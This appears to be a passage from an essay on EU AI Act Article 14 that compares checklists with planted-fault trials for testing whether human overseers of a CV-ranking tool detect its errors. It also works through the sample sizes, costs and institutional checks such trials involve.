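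A checklist turns the words of Article 14 into items that an auditor can tick. One example from Langer and colleagues is that the overseer "has received adequate training" to understand the system's capacities and limitations. They consider such lists efficient but potentially ineffective. A list can also never be complete, because someone could always add another item, such as how long one person may oversee a system without a break.

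The recruitment toolkit of Punzi and colleagues is much more detailed. It divides Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items, each with one to 22 questions. The provider's developers answer the questions and supply evidence, and its compliance staff use the answers to judge whether the system satisfies every item. The table paraphrases the six questions that concern point (a) and adds invented answers for the ranking tool.

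| Question for the provider | A good answer | What the answer leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Have overseers had documentation or training, including on unsuitable inputs and conditions? | A course that covers two-column CVs | Whether recruiters remember it three months later |
| What level of AI literacy do they need? | Half a day of general training | Whether half a day is enough |
| Which anomalies, dysfunctions or unexpected performance must someone report to them? | Missing dates and sudden rises in rejections | Faults that nobody put on the list |
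| How do they learn of these? | A banner above the ranking | Whether they read the banner |
| What corrective steps follow? | The provider repairs the software and ranks the applicants again | Whether anyone notices the fault in time |
| How often does monitoring take place, and how does that ensure timely and accurate detection? | A recruiter rereads 50 rejected CVs a week | How many faults the rereading finds |

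In the third and fourth questions, the overseer receives reports of faults, but point (a) also requires that overseers be able to detect faults themselves. The last question comes closest to addressing this ability, because a provider can hardly answer it well without some figure for how many faults its monitoring finds.

Elsewhere in the toolkit, Punzi and colleagues ask providers to match every identified risk with an oversight measure. They also ask how the provider verifies that recruiters interpret the output correctly, and how often it tests this, for example with simulated misuse. A provider could answer with trial results, but also with a customer survey. In their worked example, Punzi and colleagues suggest the output of interpretability techniques as evidence that overseers can interpret a score. This would show an authority what recruiters see on the screen, but not what they conclude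 from it.

An authority can therefore learn more from a missing answer than from a complete set. If the provider cannot say how a recruiter would learn that the software is losing dates, the system probably fails point (a). A provider that answers all six questions well has considered the problem and arranged training, alerts and checks, but it has not shown that a recruiter would notice a fault. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers could have ticked the item for warning participants about discrimination, yet the participants still followed the discriminatory system.

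There is also no evidence yet that completing the toolkit makes a system easier to oversee. Punzi and colleagues leave user studies and the involvement of job applicants and civil society groups to future work.

### A trial with planted faults

Langer and colleagues describe the alternative in outline. Overseers monitor a system for a set time, and researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correctly override bad decisions. The provider of the ranking tool could organise such a trial as follows:

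1. Choose faults from the risk management file that could harm applicants, such as lost dates or low scores after career breaks. Ask someone outside the design team to add faults that the instructions for use do not mention, because point (a) also covers unexpected performance.
2. Write down in advance what a recruiter must do for a fault to count as detected, how soon, and how many false alarms are acceptable.
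3. Recruit people who do the job at customers' companies, and give them only the training and instructions that customers normally get. The provider's own engineers would know too much.
4. Hide the faults among sound cases at a realistic rate, with the usual workload and deadlines. Use old applications, so that nobody loses a job because of a planted fault. Tell participants that the study concerns the software, and explain the planted faults afterwards.
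5. Score detection, delay and false alarms, and record whether participants took the right action.

The trial has to count false alarms because a recruiter who flagged every application would catch every fault. For delay, the provider should report the share of recruiters who noticed the fault within a fixed number of applications, such as eight out of ten within 50, rather than an average. Suppose the tool starts losing dates halfway through the trial. Eight of ten recruiters report this after 30 applications on average, and the other two have still not noticed after 200. An average delay of 30 would leave out the two worst results.

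Langer and colleagues point out that some requirements have no clear ground truth. Planting faults also partly solves this problem. In ordinary use, nobody may know whether a ranking is unfair, but researchers running a trial know that the tool marks down career breaks because they made it do so. They still have to choose which definition of fairness the planted fault breaches.

A small bias of this kind shows only in the combined records, so the provider should test whether the people who monitor those records can notice it using the dashboard that customers receive.

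### How many faults are enough?

Suppose the provider wants to claim that overseers detect at least 95% of faults like those in the trial. The Act sets no such figure, so this is only an example. If the true detection rate were 95%, the chance of catching every planted fault would be:

0.95⁵⁸ ≈ 5.1% for 58 faults

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8% for 59 faults

If the true rate were lower, the chance would be even smaller. So if overseers catch all of 59 independent faults, the provider can claim a detection rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. If they miss one, the provider can't make that claim, because 58 catches out of 59 support a rate of only about 92%. To allow for one miss, the provider needs 93 faults, and to allow for two, it needs 124.

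Even overseers who detect 99% of faults would catch all 59, and so pass this test, only 55% of the time. The experiments on unaided detection suggest that most people would do far worse, so a provider may have to claim a lower detection rate. Catching 80 of 100 faults, for example, supports a rate of at least 72%. Whether that is enough depends on how much harm the missed faults would do and what other safeguards would catch them.

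The faults also have to be independent. If one broken link spoils 59 rankings, the recruiter has found one fault, not 59. Results from the same person are also related, because an alert recruiter will tend to catch most faults and a careless one will miss several. The simplest solution is to recruit 59 people and give each of them one fault. If ten recruiters see six faults each, and the correlation between one recruiter's results is 0.1, the 60 results are worth roughly:

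60 ÷ (1 + 5 × 0.1) = 40 independent results

Catching all of them would support a claim of about 93%.

The claim covers only the kinds of fault in the trial. If the provider chose the ten easiest faults in its risk file and repeated each six times, a perfect score would be little evidence of how overseers would handle the others. The provider should draw the faults at random from the file and report the results for faults not listed there separately.

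### Realistic rates, cost and updates

Rare faults make a trial expensive. The table assumes that a recruiter spends two minutes on each application and costs €40 an hour.

| Share of applications with a planted fault | Applications needed for 59 faults | Recruiters' time | Cost of that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 590 | 20 hours | €790 |
| 2% | 2,950 | 98 hours | €3,900 |
| 1% | 5,900 | 197 hours | €7,900 |

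People object more readily when faults are common, so a trial at the 10% rate would overstate detection if faults were rarer in real use. For the loan officer in the earlier example, the detection rate measured in the trial would be nearly twice the true rate if only 1% of real decisions were wrong.

A trial can keep the fault rate low by spreading planted faults over months of ordinary work. Airport software similarly adds images of fictional weapons to X-rays of real bags to check whether screeners notice them. An employer that tried this with the ranking tool would have to make sure the tool withdrew each planted fault before it affected an applicant. The planted faults would still raise the total. If 1% of applications have real faults and the trial adds faults to another 1%, recruiters meet twice as many faults as usual.

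Such a study takes up recruiters' time. Langer and colleagues point out that planning it and interpreting the results also takes expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction. The results may not transfer from one workplace to another. A trial with a bank's full-time recruiters is weak evidence about a small firm whose owner reads applications in the evening. If the provider sells to both kinds of firm, its trial should include people from both.

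It is also unclear how often a provider should repeat a trial. Langer and colleagues mention updates and changes of staff as possible reasons to repeat one. A full trial after every monthly update would be excessive. The provider could repeat the full trial when an update changes the screen, the instructions or the pattern of errors, and run a small one otherwise. If the small trial contained ten planted faults, overseers who still detect 95% of faults would miss three or more about 1% of the time. If their detection rate had fallen to 60%, they would miss that many 83% of the time. The small trial would usually reveal a large decline, but not a slight one.

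Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists and trials, using a trial where a checklist does not give a clear enough result. For the ranking tool, the provider can use a checklist to confirm whether a stop button exists and whether customers received the instructions. It could then reserve the trial for faults that would exclude people from jobs and that no alert reliably catches. This would be more affordable for small providers, which Langer and colleagues expect to suffer most from the lack of clear standards.

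### Checking the overseers, or blaming them

A successful trial shows that recruiters can find faults, but they may stop looking after it ends. Johann Laux argues in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, and that institutions should plan for their failures. His model is democratic government, where officials have to give reasons for their decisions, serve limited terms and answer to courts, so the system does not depend on their being trustworthy.

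An employer could apply the same idea by having recruiters record why they accepted a sample of the tool's rejections. A colleague from another team could recheck that sample, and the employer could give the oversight role to someone else every six months. The provider can specify checks like these in the instructions as measures for the deployer under Article 14(3). The records would give the provider and the employer evidence from ordinary use. However, a second recruiter may miss the same problems as the first, or may check less carefully because someone has already looked.

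Both trials and institutional checks can lead providers and employers to blame overseers for flaws in the design. If recruiters miss 20 of 59 planted faults, the provider could conclude that they need more training, or the employer could discipline those who missed the most. But the cause might be a screen that never shows the missing dates. Article 14 requires the provider to supply a system that suitable people can oversee, so poor results from typical, properly trained recruiters are first of all evidence against the system.

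The provider can reduce this risk by not sharing individual scores with employers and by comparing designs, which Langer and colleagues also propose. Suppose 60 recruiters use the current screen and 60 similar recruiters use one with a column for dates. If 20 in the first group and 50 in the second catch the fault, the current screen explains most of the first group's misses. If only 20 in each group catch it, the column does not help, and the provider should try another measure, such as having the tool withhold a ranking when dates are missing.

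A provider that assesses its own system also has a reason not to run a trial, because an authority could later ask for the results, and poor ones would be more damaging than anything a completed checklist is likely to contain. The Commission could weaken that incentive in its guidelines by saying when it expects a trial, and by treating a poor result that led to a better design as evidence of compliance.
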